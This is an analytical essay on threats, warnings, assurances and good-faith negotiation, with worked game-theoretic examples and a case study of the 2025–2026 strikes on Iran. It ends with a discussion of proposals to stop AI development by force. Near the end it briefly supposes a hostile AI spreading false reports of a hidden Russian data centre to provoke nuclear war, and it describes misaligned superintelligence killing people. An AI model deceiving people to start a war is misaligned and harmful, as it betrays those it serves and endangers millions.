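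An attack might also have taught readers that China was more dangerous than they had thought, which would be a sensible reason for taking a harder line. The experiment compared a collision with a near miss to separate the two effects. The Chinese pilot flies the same way in both stories, and whether anyone dies depends only on luck, so readers should learn little about China from the difference. Support for using force was still higher after the collision (58%) than after the near miss (46%). The storm had no detectable effect, which suggests that people were not just trying to make an earlier loss worthwhile. Dafoe and colleagues think honour and reputation explain the pattern, because people feel that backing down after another country has hurt them will be humiliating or will invite further harm.

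I think the experiment is good evidence that a first strike can harden the public it is meant to frighten, but weaker evidence about warnings, because nobody in it received one. The volunteers were also responding to an imaginary crisis, at no risk to themselves. The researchers rely on history for evidence about purely verbal demands. In the XYZ affair of the 1790s, French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats, and the American public responded with fury and support for a stronger military. The researchers also note that governments seldom make explicit public threats and often deliver demands in private, which would make sense if those governments feared provoking people.

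A leader can make the problem worse by complaining about the threat. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) use evidence from China to argue, in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more public disapproval if they then fail to act toughly. Suppose that in the game a public ultimatum makes it more humiliating for the host state to give way to a firm opponent, so that its loss from doing so rises from 2 to 6. The state will now carry on unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in three, whereas before the ultimatum a chance above one in five would have stopped it. If giving way would mean a loss of more than 10, no threat of this war will work.

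Provocation may also help the side making the threat. Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, show in a formal model that signals can be more convincing because they provoke. Presumably, a government that did not mean to fight would avoid enraging its opponent. But such a signal works by making war more likely if it fails.

The threats against power plants in March 2026 fit Schelling's distinction fairly well. Trump's ultimatum over the Strait of Hormuz failed, but Iran's counter-threat seems to have worked. Trump demanded a public concession from Iran, while Iran only needed him not to carry out an attack he had threatened. One pair of threats is weak evidence, especially since Iran had already shown that it would attack targets in the Gulf.

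### Why a threat needs an assurance

The threat "One more step and I shoot" gives someone a reason to stop only if he believes he will not be shot when he stops. Schelling made this point in the 1960s, and Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, has built a theory of coercion on it. He calls the promise implied by every such threat a "coercive assurance". He counted the threats and assurances in published US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

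Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise not to attack a state that complies less believable. Bombers on the runway show that a state is able and willing to attack, but the target may also conclude that the state has already decided to. In the game, suppose the host state is certain that refusal means war, in which it would lose 10. If it gives way it loses 2, but it fears that the striking state will attack anyway, which would bring its loss to 12. If it puts the chance of that at 30%, it expects to lose 5 by giving way, so it complies. If the striking state then sends more bombers and the host state's estimate rises to 90%, its expected loss from giving way rises to 11. It then does better to refuse, even though the threat is fully credible.

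A target may expect punishment after complying even if the government making the threat is sincere. That government may have other demands backed by the same punishment, or it may be unable to control an ally that has its own bombers. Complying may also require the target to confess to something, and the target may fear that the confession will lead to new demands. Pauly finds the problem of other demands in South Africa, whose leaders thought in the 1970s and 1980s that giving way on nuclear weapons would not end sanctions against apartheid. He finds the effects of losing hope of relief in recordings from Iraq, in which Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

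According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less believable, so a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. The United States has damaged its own reputation. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programmes in 2003 after American and British negotiators worked hard to convince him that he would not be the next Saddam Hussein. In 2011, American and British air power helped overthrow him. In 2018, the United States reimposed the sanctions on Iran that it had lifted under the nuclear agreement.

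Some cases are awkward for the theory. Pauly acknowledges that Iran scaled back its work on a weapon in 2003, under the threat implied by the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. He replies that the concession was partial and that Iran moved to work it could more easily deny. He adds that Iran began negotiating the 2015 agreement only after the threat of an Israeli attack had receded. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, since the sanctions were severe by then and both countries had new leaders or policies.

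The lack of an assurance affects who is to blame. If a state will be attacked whether or not it complies, its refusal did not cause the attack, and a warning only gives it notice. In 2001 George W. Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden and other members of al-Qaeda or share their fate. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, quotes his later explanation that exposing the Taliban's defiance "would firm up our justification for a military strike". The Taliban could have handed the men over, and the demand was reasonable after al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people. But if Bush meant to attack whatever the answer, the refusal is little help in deciding who was responsible for the war, and the case for the war has to rest on the attacks of 11 September.

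After the war of June 2025, Iran's leaders had reasons to doubt American and Israeli assurances. Once the attackers also wanted to change the government, it is hard to name any concession short of giving up power that would have kept those leaders safe. That weakens the claim that they brought the war on themselves by not heeding warnings. It does not excuse the missiles that Iran then fired at its neighbours' airports, because a state convinced that it will be attacked anyway has a reason to keep a means of defence, but not to attack bystanders.

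### Your money or your life

A clear and credible warning does not necessarily shift responsibility to the target, even if the target could avoid harm by complying. Suppose a robber points a gun at a passer-by and says "your money or your life", and he is known for letting people go once they pay. The passer-by has a last clear chance to avoid being shot. If she keeps her purse and he shoots her, she may have been unwise, but he is wholly to blame for her death.

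A police officer who tells a man to drop a knife and let go of his hostage makes a threat with the same structure as the robber's. If the man refuses and the officer shoots him, most of us would blame the man, because the officer had a right to make the demand and to back it with force. The robber had neither right. A warning therefore cannot justify an otherwise unjustified strike. At most, it can affect how much blame each side bears when there was already some case for using force.

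Within that limit, a warning can matter a good deal. If the host state is building a bomb that it means to use, its leaders are already doing wrong. Once they know that their neighbours will attack unless they stop, continuing also exposes their own people to a war they could prevent. A warning also helps the striking state, which can then say that it tried something short of force. The Hague Convention of 1907 on the opening of hostilities requires a previous and explicit warning, which may take the form of an ultimatum. A state that had time to give a warning but didn't may be to blame for a war that the warning could have prevented, even if its cause was good.

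A host state that is doing nothing wrong is closer to the passer-by. It does not wrong the striking state by refusing an unjust demand, but it may wrong other people. If a robber holds a gun to a customer's head and the bank clerk refuses out of pride to open the till, the clerk has failed the customer, though the robber is no less guilty of murder if he fires. Similarly, a government may owe it to thousands of people to close a plant it hardly needs if closing it would save their lives. Those people could reproach the government for refusing, but the striking state could not, since it is the one threatening to kill them. Giving in also has a drawback, because other governments will learn that such threats work.

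A warning also does not increase how much force is permissible. A shopkeeper who puts up a sign saying he shoots thieves may not shoot a boy for taking chocolate, even if the boy has read the sign. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. Schelling classed this as a threat of a disproportionate act. If Kennedy had carried it out after a single missile, the announcement would not have made the deaths of millions of Soviet civilians any easier to justify.

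The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can nevertheless be right to form such an intention if doing so is likely to prevent a great evil, even though it would be wrong to act on it. Others think it cannot be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. But even on Kavka's view, a government whose threat has failed needs some other reason to carry it out, because the reason for making the threat was that it might prevent the evil.

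Warnings also fail to reach many of the people at risk. The host state's leaders heard the striking state's demand and chose how to respond. The cleaners at the plant and the dock workers in the third state had no say in that choice, so nobody can justify harming them by saying that they were warned.

### Bluffs, vague red lines and lost messages

A state that threatens an attack it never means to carry out may still be responsible for a war, because the host state may believe the threat. Schelling warned that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming regardless has more reason to strike first. Like McMahan's bluffer, the bluffing state may have no right to complain if the host state, on good evidence, fires on its bases first. Bluffs also make later warnings less credible, so a host state that has ignored three empty ultimatums makes an understandable mistake if it ignores a fourth that is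 real.

Governments often draw unclear red lines on purpose. Schelling gives the example of President Eisenhower, who said that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on the island of Quemoy, depending on whether it was part of an assault on Taiwan. Vagueness lets a state discourage more behaviour than it is willing to fight over, but it also encourages the other side to test the limit in small steps.

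Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and it seems fair that a state that gains from being vague should likewise bear more of the responsibility when an opponent honestly misreads it. How far this excuses the opponent depends on what it did. In 2012 Barack Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used in Syria would be a red line for the United States. Nobody could say how many that was, so the Syrian government might fairly have claimed to be unsure what Obama would do, but not whether gassing civilians was wrong. Enriching uranium is different, because a state may have a right to do it up to some level, and a neighbour that would go to war if enrichment passed a certain level ought to say what that level is.

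A warning that never arrives cannot make the target's conduct any worse. The more common problem is a warning that arrives and is not believed. In one of China's attempts to warn the Americans off the 38th parallel in 1950, its premier, Zhou Enlai, gave a message to India's ambassador in Beijing. American officials discounted it because they thought the ambassador unreliable. They were at fault if they dismissed it because it was unwelcome. But China was also relying on a single intermediary to prevent a war between great powers, although it had few other choices without an embassy in Washington.

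The reply to a threat can also fail to get through in time. In May 1940 a German commander threatened to destroy Rotterdam from the air unless it surrendered, and he prepared a raid to make the threat credible. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes how the city was surrendering and the commander ordered a halt, but his order reached the air base late and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives anyway. A state that sets a deadline therefore has to keep a channel open for the other side to accept, and keep the ability to call off the attack. This is hard to reconcile with making a threat credible by giving up the power to stop, because the more of that power a state gives up, the less its promise to stop is worth.

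## What does good-faith negotiation require, and what if the strike comes during talks?

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. Iran's foreign minister called the attack a betrayal of diplomacy. Israel and the United States attacked on 28 February 2026, two days after the negotiators had met in Geneva and agreed to continue the following week. American officials said afterwards that Iran had never been serious about a deal. Judging either complaint requires a standard for good-faith negotiation.

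### What the law requires

The closest legal precedent is a dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees. In the 1950s France planned to dam the lake and divert its water to generate electricity. The water normally ran down the river Carol into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. France promised to return all of it to the river through a tunnel before the border. Spain objected that France could then cut off the river whenever it liked, and argued that France needed Spain's consent to build.

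The arbitrators sided with France. According to the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), no rule forbids a state to put itself in a position from which it could seriously injure a neighbour by breaking its promises. The arbitrators refused to presume bad faith, and noted that states constantly acquire technology they could use to harm each other without having to ask permission first. Requiring Spain's agreement would have given Spain a veto over what France did on French land.

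France still had to negotiate in good faith. The arbitrators said this duty would be breached by conduct such as breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally, ignoring agreed procedures, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. France easily met this standard. It first offered only compensation, then the return of some of the water, then all of it, and finally a flow timed to suit Spanish farmers. Spain's delegation replied that it could accept no diversion at all, so there was no point in discussing quantities. Even then, the arbitrators said, Spain's intransigence would not have freed France from giving Spain's interests a reasonable place in the final design.

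This supports the host state to some extent, because a worried neighbour that has no veto over a project can hardly have a general right to stop it by bombing. But nobody claimed that France was building the dam to hurt Spain, and France had not broken any earlier promise about the water. A government that enriches uranium close to weapons grade and keeps inspectors away from the material has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt.

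In a dispute over how West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands should divide the North Sea bed, the ICJ (1969) held that negotiations must be "meaningful", which they are not if either side insists on its own position without considering any change. Denmark and the Netherlands believed that the law obliged West Germany to accept a boundary equally distant from the coasts, so they saw no reason to move, and West Germany could not accept the result. The court found, without accusing anyone of lying, that their earlier talks had not met the standard, and left them to try again. A government can therefore sincerely believe it is right and still not be negotiating, which is a problem both for a state that claims a right to enrich uranium and for one that demands no enrichment at all.

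Proving bad faith is harder. In *Application of the Interim Accord* (2011), the ICJ rejected Greece's accusation that its northern neighbour had negotiated in bad faith over the name Macedonia. The judges said that sixteen years without agreement did not in itself prove bad faith, because good faith does not depend on the result. They required "clear and convincing evidence", though it could be circumstantial. Leaders on both sides had made inflexible public statements, but both sides had also shown some movement in the talks, and the UN mediator had said at the time that they were negotiating in earnest. The judges gave his remarks real weight, which matters for the Omani evidence about Iran.

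A state that proves the other side's bad faith may claim that it is no longer obliged to negotiate, but this does not give it a right to use force.

### How long must talks go on?

Moral philosophers usually say that war must be a last resort, and the legal requirement of necessity is similar. Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that attacking Iran while negotiations were under way was "hardly a defensive act that was strictly necessary".

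Taken literally, though, force could never be a last resort because, as Walzer has pointed out, a government can always try something else or try the same thing again. A more usable version is that force is a last resort when no peaceful option is promising enough to justify the risk of trying it. That risk depends on what happens during the talks. Suppose another three months of talks has a one-in-five chance of preventing a war that would kill 5,000 people, which would save 1,000 lives on average. If the delay also raises by one percentage point the chance of a nuclear attack that would kill 50,000 people, it adds 500 deaths on average, and the government should keep talking. If the delay raises that chance by three points, it adds 1,500 deaths on average, and waiting is the worse choice.

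Governments can change these figures by agreeing to pause the disputed actions while they talk. In the Lanoux case, the arbitrators thought it normal for both sides to suspend the full exercise of their rights during negotiations. But they would not assume that such a promise lasted until the sides reached an agreement, because the side that preferred the status quo would then have no reason to settle. France had given one of its later commissions three months to finish. Iran and six other powers made a similar arrangement in November 2013, with Iran agreeing to stop enriching uranium above 5% in return for limited sanctions relief. Delay then harmed both sides much less, and they kept talking until they reached the nuclear agreement of July 2015.

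A striking state's impatience is more reasonable if the host state has rejected a fair freeze on the dangerous activity. The striking state will find it harder to argue that it could not wait if it never sought a freeze, or if it attacked when the activity had already stopped.

### A demand meant to be refused

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb student shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Ministers in Vienna suspected that Serbian officials were involved, and they were partly right, because the head of Serbia's military intelligence had helped the plotters. When the ministers met on 7 July, most wanted to make demands so far-reaching that Serbia would almost certainly refuse them, which would give Austria-Hungary a reason for war. Only the Hungarian prime minister objected, and he agreed a week later.

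Austria-Hungary waited to deliver its ultimatum until 23 July, when the French president would have left Russia and could not easily plan a response with the tsar. Serbia had 48 hours to accept ten demands, including that Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on Serbian soil. Serbia refused that demand, accepted or hedged on the rest, and offered to submit the dispute to the tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers. The Austro-Hungarian envoy, who had orders to accept only complete agreement, looked over the reply and left Belgrade by the next train. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. That same day, the emperor of its ally Germany read Serbia's answer and wrote that it removed every reason for war.

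The historian Christopher Clark argues in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) that Serbia's reply conceded much less than it appeared to, and that the ultimatum was milder than the terms NATO put to Yugoslavia before bombing it in 1999. He may be right on both points, but that would not make the ultimatum honest. Harsh terms can be sincere if the government making them would be content to see them accepted. The ministers in Vienna would have been disappointed if Serbia had accepted, so they could not fairly blame the war on its refusal, though they had a real grievance over the murder. The best evidence against them is the minutes of their own meeting, which outsiders could not read until after the war.

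### Why honest talks can fail

Two governments can both want a deal, tell the truth and still end up fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon reasoned that because war harms both sides, there should nearly always be a settlement they would both prefer. They may miss it because each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has a motive to exaggerate them. They may also face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer a deal to war but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it later.

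A coming shift in power can create such a problem. Suppose the striking state and the host state are arguing over a province that yields 100 in income this year and 100 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes both years' income, and the war costs each side 10. The striking state has an 80% chance of winning now. Next year the host state will have finished a new weapon, and the striking state's chance will fall to 30%.

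1. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the striking state and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to the host state.
2. If they instead share the income 80–20 each year, the striking state gets 160 and the host state gets 40, so both do better than in a war.
3. Next year, however, the host state could get 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 20. The striking state could get only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Any new bargain would leave the striking state with somewhere between 20 and 40.
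4. The host state could try to make up for this in advance by giving away the whole 100 this year. The striking state would then end up with at most 140, which is still less than the 150 it expects from fighting now.

The striking state therefore attacks, even though both sides would have preferred the 80–20 deal. The host state may be sincere when it promises to keep the deal, but next year it will have both the means and a reason to demand more.

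Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause many such failures. If the weapon in the example only reduced the striking state's chance of winning to 70%, the two states could agree to give the striking state 95 this year and 60 next year. Over the two years, it would get 155 and the host state 45, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement when the weapon was ready.

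The other solution is to bargain over the weapon itself. If the host state gives up the weapon and can prove it, the balance of power doesn't change and the 80–20 deal holds in both years. But because the host state is still weak, the other side could force it down to 10 next year or attack it anyway, so a deal to disarm also needs a credible assurance against both.

The model explains why a government might attack, but it doesn't show that the attack is justified. In the example, nobody was going to invade the striking state. It went to war to avoid accepting a smaller share of a province it may have had no right to. A state that fears for its people's lives has a much better case for attacking than one that fears a worse bargain. It also matters who made the promises hard to believe. A host state that expels inspectors contributes to the problem, as does a striking state that has walked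 away from the last agreement.

### When one side cannot see what the other is building

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, argues that a shift in power starts with a government's decision to build a weapon. Starting would be pointless if a rival could watch the work and would attack before it was finished, so a programme that everyone can see should lead to neither a weapon nor a war. The danger comes from programmes that can be hidden, because the host state may gamble on not being caught and its rival may attack on suspicion alone. The paper uses this argument to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

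In the province example, even a small suspicion may be enough to make war the better choice for the striking state. Suppose that in peacetime the two states split evenly whatever they save by not fighting. If the host state is building nothing, the striking state gets 80 each year, or 160 in total. If the host state is secretly building the weapon, the striking state gets 80 this year and 30 next year, or 110 in total. When the chance of a secret weapon is *q*, peace is worth 160 − 50*q* on average to the striking state, and war is worth 150, so war is better once *q* is above 20%. If a striking state attacks whenever it puts the chance at 25%, and its estimates are accurate, three out of four of those attacks will be on a state that was building nothing.

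An innocent host state therefore has a strong reason to let inspectors in, even if it resents them. For this reason, Iran's decision to keep the IAEA out of its bombed sites after June 2025 was dangerous, whatever the sites contained. But inspectors' reports can also help an attacker find targets.

### The talks of 2025

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, to propose talks, and reportedly gave him two months to reach a deal. Oman mediated five rounds in Muscat and Rome between 12 April and 23 May, led by Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister.

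Iran and the United States disagreed mainly about uranium enrichment. Iran was willing to discuss limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief, but would not stop enriching. The American position changed several times. In April Witkoff spoke of a 3.67% limit, the level in the 2015 agreement, and a day later said that Iran must eliminate its enrichment programme. At the end of May Washington sent a written proposal that, according to press reports, would have allowed some low-level enrichment for a time. On 2 June Trump said that he would allow none. Khamenei rejected the American proposal two days later, and Iranian officials said they would send a counterproposal.

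In a separate dispute over inspections, the IAEA complained that Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. When the agency's board found against Iran on 12 June, Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant. This was provocative, but it did not end the talks, and the next round was still set for 15 June.

After Israel attacked on 13 June, Trump pointed out that he had given Iran sixty days and this was day 61. An announced deadline is fairer than a surprise, and Iran had been slow. But the United States had agreed to a meeting after the deadline, so Iran could reasonably have thought the deadline had been extended. Two Israeli officials told the news site Axios that Trump had only pretended to oppose an Israeli attack, so that the Iranians on Israel's target list would not move. If that is true, his government was using the talks as cover. But officials who have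 just carried out a surprise attack may exaggerate how well they planned it. On 19 June the White House said Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the war, and American bombers struck three days later.

### Geneva, February 2026

Talks resumed in Oman on 6 February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that they seemed to be back at the starting point, and that the United States brought its top commander in the Middle East for the first time, in dress uniform. On 22 February, Araghchi said that a solution was within reach but that the American military build-up would not pressure Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran-US Nuclear Talks Set to Resume in Geneva on Feb. 26* (2026). The third and final round lasted about six hours.

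*U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) gives the fullest account of that round. Davenport works for the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours negotiated limits on weapons, and she thinks the attack was illegal. She had not seen Iran's written offer but had descriptions of it from officials who knew its contents. Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, gave his version to CBS News the day after the talks and the day before the attack (*Omani Foreign Minister Badr Albusaidi tells "Face the Nation" a U.S.-Iran deal*).

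| Issue | American demand | Iran's offer, according to Davenport | Albusaidi's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | None | A pause of several years, then up to 20% for research reactors | Matters less if Iran keeps no stockpile |
| Nuclear plants | Dismantle them | Up to 30 cascades (linked groups) of advanced centrifuges | Experts would work out Iran's real needs |
| Existing 60% uranium | Remove it from Iran | Dilute it to lower levels | Dilute it to the natural level and turn it into fuel |
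| Future stockpile | None, with no enrichment | No build-up of enriched gas | No build-up |

Albusaidi said that the broad terms could be agreed "tomorrow" and carried out within three months. He also said that Iran had offered the IAEA full access if there was a deal, and might eventually admit American inspectors. As the mediator, he wanted the talks to succeed, and he was trying to stop a war he could see coming. The terms under discussion suggest that he made the offer sound more settled than it was. Iran still wanted to enrich to 20%, more than five times the limit in the 2015 agreement, and Davenport herself thinks the plan was too loose to be a good safeguard against a bomb. The negotiators had not discussed verification in detail. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, later said that there had been "no agreement" but that "maybe" a deal was possible.

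Britain's view of Iran's offer is disputed. Middle East Eye (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that Jonathan Powell, the British national security adviser, had attended the final talks and found the offer surprisingly good. Reuters (2026) reported that a spokesperson for the prime minister denied that Powell had been part of the talks.

Witkoff gave a very different account. He said the Iranians opened by claiming an "inalienable right" to enrich and announcing that they had 460 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for eleven bombs. According to i24NEWS, he said they were proud of this and rejected an American proposal to halt enrichment for ten years in return for free fuel. In Iran International's *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on ‘inalienable right’*, he says this refusal showed that Iran wanted enrichment only for weapons.

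Iran's refusal of free fuel is weak evidence that it wanted a bomb, because a government that regarded enrichment as a matter of national pride, or that distrusted the supplier, would also have refused. Iran had reason for distrust. Trump had abandoned the 2015 agreement while Iran was keeping to it, and Davenport points out that Congress could have blocked the fuel. The remark about eleven bombs may have been a threat or a reminder of what Iran was offering to give up. It revealed little, because the IAEA had already published the size of the stockpile.

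If Witkoff did offer a ten-year halt, the two sides were closer than the table suggests. Iran had proposed a pause of several years, so they disagreed partly over how long the pause should last, and negotiators usually settle that kind of disagreement in further talks.

Witkoff also seems to have misunderstood some of what he heard. He took a seven- or eight-year supply of fuel at a research reactor in Tehran as proof of a secret stockpile. Davenport replies that the IAEA had publicly recorded the fuel and that there was too little of it for one bomb. Davenport adds that Iran would have needed to turn the fuel back into gas, and that Israel had since destroyed the plant Iran had used for this. Witkoff faulted Iran for not discussing missiles, although he said the United States had decided to leave missiles to Iran's neighbours.

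A government that misunderstands an offer is not negotiating in bad faith. But when the alternative to a deal is war, it has a duty to send negotiators who can tell a good offer from a bad one, or at least to have an expert check the offer before it gives up on talks.

### Was either side acting in bad faith?

The public evidence falls well short of proving that Iran was negotiating in bad faith. Iran made concessions on its stockpile and offered to pause enrichment. Its insistence on a right to enrich resembles the Danish and Dutch position on the North Sea, which the ICJ thought unhelpful but not dishonest. Iran did break its safeguards obligations by keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites, and this made all its promises harder to believe. Nobody knows whether it would have accepted inspections strict enough to make up for that lost trust, because the attack came before the technical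 talks.

The case against the United States is stronger, because its negotiators agreed to technical talks on Monday 2 March and it attacked on the Saturday before. The arbitrators in the Lanoux case listed breaking off talks without justification as a breach of good faith, and nobody has shown that anything happened between the agreement and the attack to justify it. Davenport thinks, partly on the basis of New York Times reporting, that Trump had probably decided on war by the time the Geneva round ended. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report whose headline attributed the timing to a chance to kill Iran's leaders. If Trump had already decided, the round was a sham on the American side, even if Witkoff was sincere. If he decided on 27 February, when he told reporters he was "not happy" with the talks, he was impatient and badly advised, which is a different fault. As with Vienna in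 1914, the government's own records may be needed to establish when the decision was made.

The attack is hard to defend as a last resort on nuclear grounds whichever of these is true. Trump said on 4 March that Iran would have had a weapon within two weeks, but his director of national intelligence told Congress a fortnight later that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment programme since June. Iran's existing uranium was a real worry because it might have been usable in a crude bomb without further enrichment. But Iran had offered to dilute that uranium, and waiting until the following week to discuss the offer would probably have added little risk.

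Israel was not a party to the talks, so it could not have negotiated in bad faith, though it still had to show that force was necessary. Just Security reports Benjamin Netanyahu's claim that Iran was renewing its nuclear and missile programmes at new sites that Israel could not hit. If this was true, delay was more dangerous for Israel than American intelligence implied. The claim about missiles is the more plausible part of the argument, but the Geneva talks had excluded missiles, so the failure of those talks could not show that diplomacy on missiles was exhausted.

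### What happens to later promises

Talks cannot fully protect a host state from attack, because a government could then prolong them until its weapon was ready. But a state that has lost patience can set a deadline, say what would satisfy it, and announce that the talks are over before it attacks. Doing so gives up surprise, which helped the attackers who killed Khamenei considerably. Japan also kept the advantage of surprise in December 1941, when its envoys in Washington delivered the message ending negotiations after the bombing of Pearl Harbor had begun.

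Attacking during talks gives a state the advantage of surprise, but makes its promises harder for an enemy to believe later. Iran resumed talks within eight months of the first attack, so one such attack need not end diplomacy. After the second, its leaders had good reason to treat an invitation to talks as a possible sign that another attack was coming. It is hard to think of an American promise that would satisfy Iran's apparent demand for guarantees against another attack. In the example of the province, a host state that thinks it will be attacked during the negotiations gains nothing by freezing work on its weapon, and may try to finish it sooner.

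A strike during talks also harms other governments. Asked on 27 February whether an Israeli strike would end his mediation, Albusaidi said, "We saw what happened last year." The next government that Oman invites to negotiate with Washington will know that an attack came the following day.

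## How do proposals to stop AI development by force deal with retaliation?

No state is known to have attacked another to stop it from building dangerous AI. Several writers have argued that states should be ready to do so, or have predicted that they will. Because the most likely targets include countries with nuclear weapons, each proposal has to account for possible retaliation.

### Why some people would consider force

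Modern AI systems learn their behaviour in training rather than having it written line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers therefore cannot simply give a system the goals they want, or say with confidence why it made a particular choice. An artificial superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of doing something else. The paper cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, while most put the chance lower.

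Others worry that the builder will keep control of the ASI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops ASI alone, and will use force to prevent it.

The two fears suggest different kinds of host state. A government that builds an ASI it cannot control endangers its own people as much as anyone else's, so it is careless or honestly mistaken. A government that wants an ASI to dominate its rivals is closer to the hostile state with the plutonium. Both fears could apply to the same project, and an outsider may not know which does.

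### Yudkowsky's essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that ASI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In March 2023 he wrote in TIME that governments should agree to shut down all large training runs in every country, including those run by their own militaries. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and say openly that they would run some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training runs.

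Many readers thought he was proposing a nuclear attack. He replied that he meant conventional strikes and still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He said the members of the agreement should attack even if the country with the data centre had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, accepting the risk of a nuclear exchange "initiated by the other country".

That does not clear the members of blame. In Yudkowsky's example, Britain, the United States and China destroy a Russian data centre, certain that Russia will answer with nuclear weapons. Russia would commit a terrible wrong by answering that way. But the three governments would have foreseen it, so they would have to justify the strike with the nuclear deaths included. They might be able to do so if the data centre was about to kill everyone and nothing gentler would have stopped it. If they were wrong about the data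 centre, they would share the blame for a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky seems to accept more of this than his critics noticed. He wrote that threatening force and then not having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it, and that people who propose a law or treaty should be frank about the force behind it. He is arguing that they should accept responsibility for the harm, and he does not say that this responsibility passes to the party they warned.

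He wants the warning for a different reason. If Russia believed that a nuclear threat would make the others back down, and they did not, there would be a war that nobody had expected. He adds that even if the data centre were harmless, the allies would still need to be clear about what they believed and what they would do. He is right that this helps prevent miscalculation, but it does not shift the blame.

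His claim that a lack of clarity started both world wars is only partly convincing, because a government can state its red line clearly and still not be believed. Britain was vague in July 1914 about whether it would fight. But in March 1939 it publicly guaranteed Poland's independence, and Hitler invaded anyway, apparently doubting that Britain would act on the guarantee.

Yudkowsky also concedes that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, so attacking one that hasn't signed would be extraordinary. He cites Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, and says that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. But Braut-Hegghammer presents evidence that the raid prompted Iraq to start a secret bomb project. Osirak is also a poor guide to how a nuclear-armed state would retaliate, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

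### An ultimatum to Washington

One online critic of the essay reversed the roles. In the critic's scenario, Xi Jinping announces that AI threatens everyone's survival and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, after which China will bomb the data centres of Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1%. The US government would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and from any other government that saw the method work. It would probably speed up its research and hide the data centres. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or start a war, and either way the danger from AI would be no smaller than before.

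The reversal is a fair test of the demand, since an American who would reject Xi's ultimatum needs to explain why Russia or China should accept the same one from Washington. An important difference is that Xi, in this story, has not offered to stop Chinese research, while the members under Yudkowsky's plan would have shut down their own training runs first. A demand is easier to accept when those making it have already complied. An outsider would also have better assurance that stopping would not give a rival the lead. The critic anticipated part of this reply and answered that a nuclear-armed state that refused to join would still face an ultimatum.

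Defenders of the essay said that Yudkowsky had only described how states enforce a treaty. But governments usually enforce treaties by withdrawing their own cooperation or imposing sanctions, and a strike on a country that never signed does not enforce anything that country agreed to. A better defence was that once the great powers had agreed, smaller countries would probably give way before anyone bombed them. This may well be true of most countries, but it does not address the case of a nuclear-armed one.

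The critic also argued that governments that feared AI enough to risk nuclear war would be willing to spend vast sums on making it safe, and could cut a defiant country off from chips and the internet. That is a strong argument for trying those measures first, though Yudkowsky could accept it and still ask what happens when they fail. The critic also imagined a hostile AI provoking a nuclear war by spreading false reports of a hidden data centre in Russia. Even without such an AI, an ordinary intelligence failure could have the same result.

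The critic conceded that the plan might make sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks extinction is nearly certain without it. Some invented figures show how much the case for a strike depends on that belief. Suppose that a strike on a data centre carries a 10% chance of a nuclear exchange that kills one billion people, or 100 million deaths on average. The table shows how many deaths the strike prevents on average, in a world of eight billion people.

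| Chance that the data centre would kill everyone | If the strike removes half of that danger | If it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 billion | 720 million |
| 10% | 400 million | 80 million |
| 1% | 40 million | 8 million |

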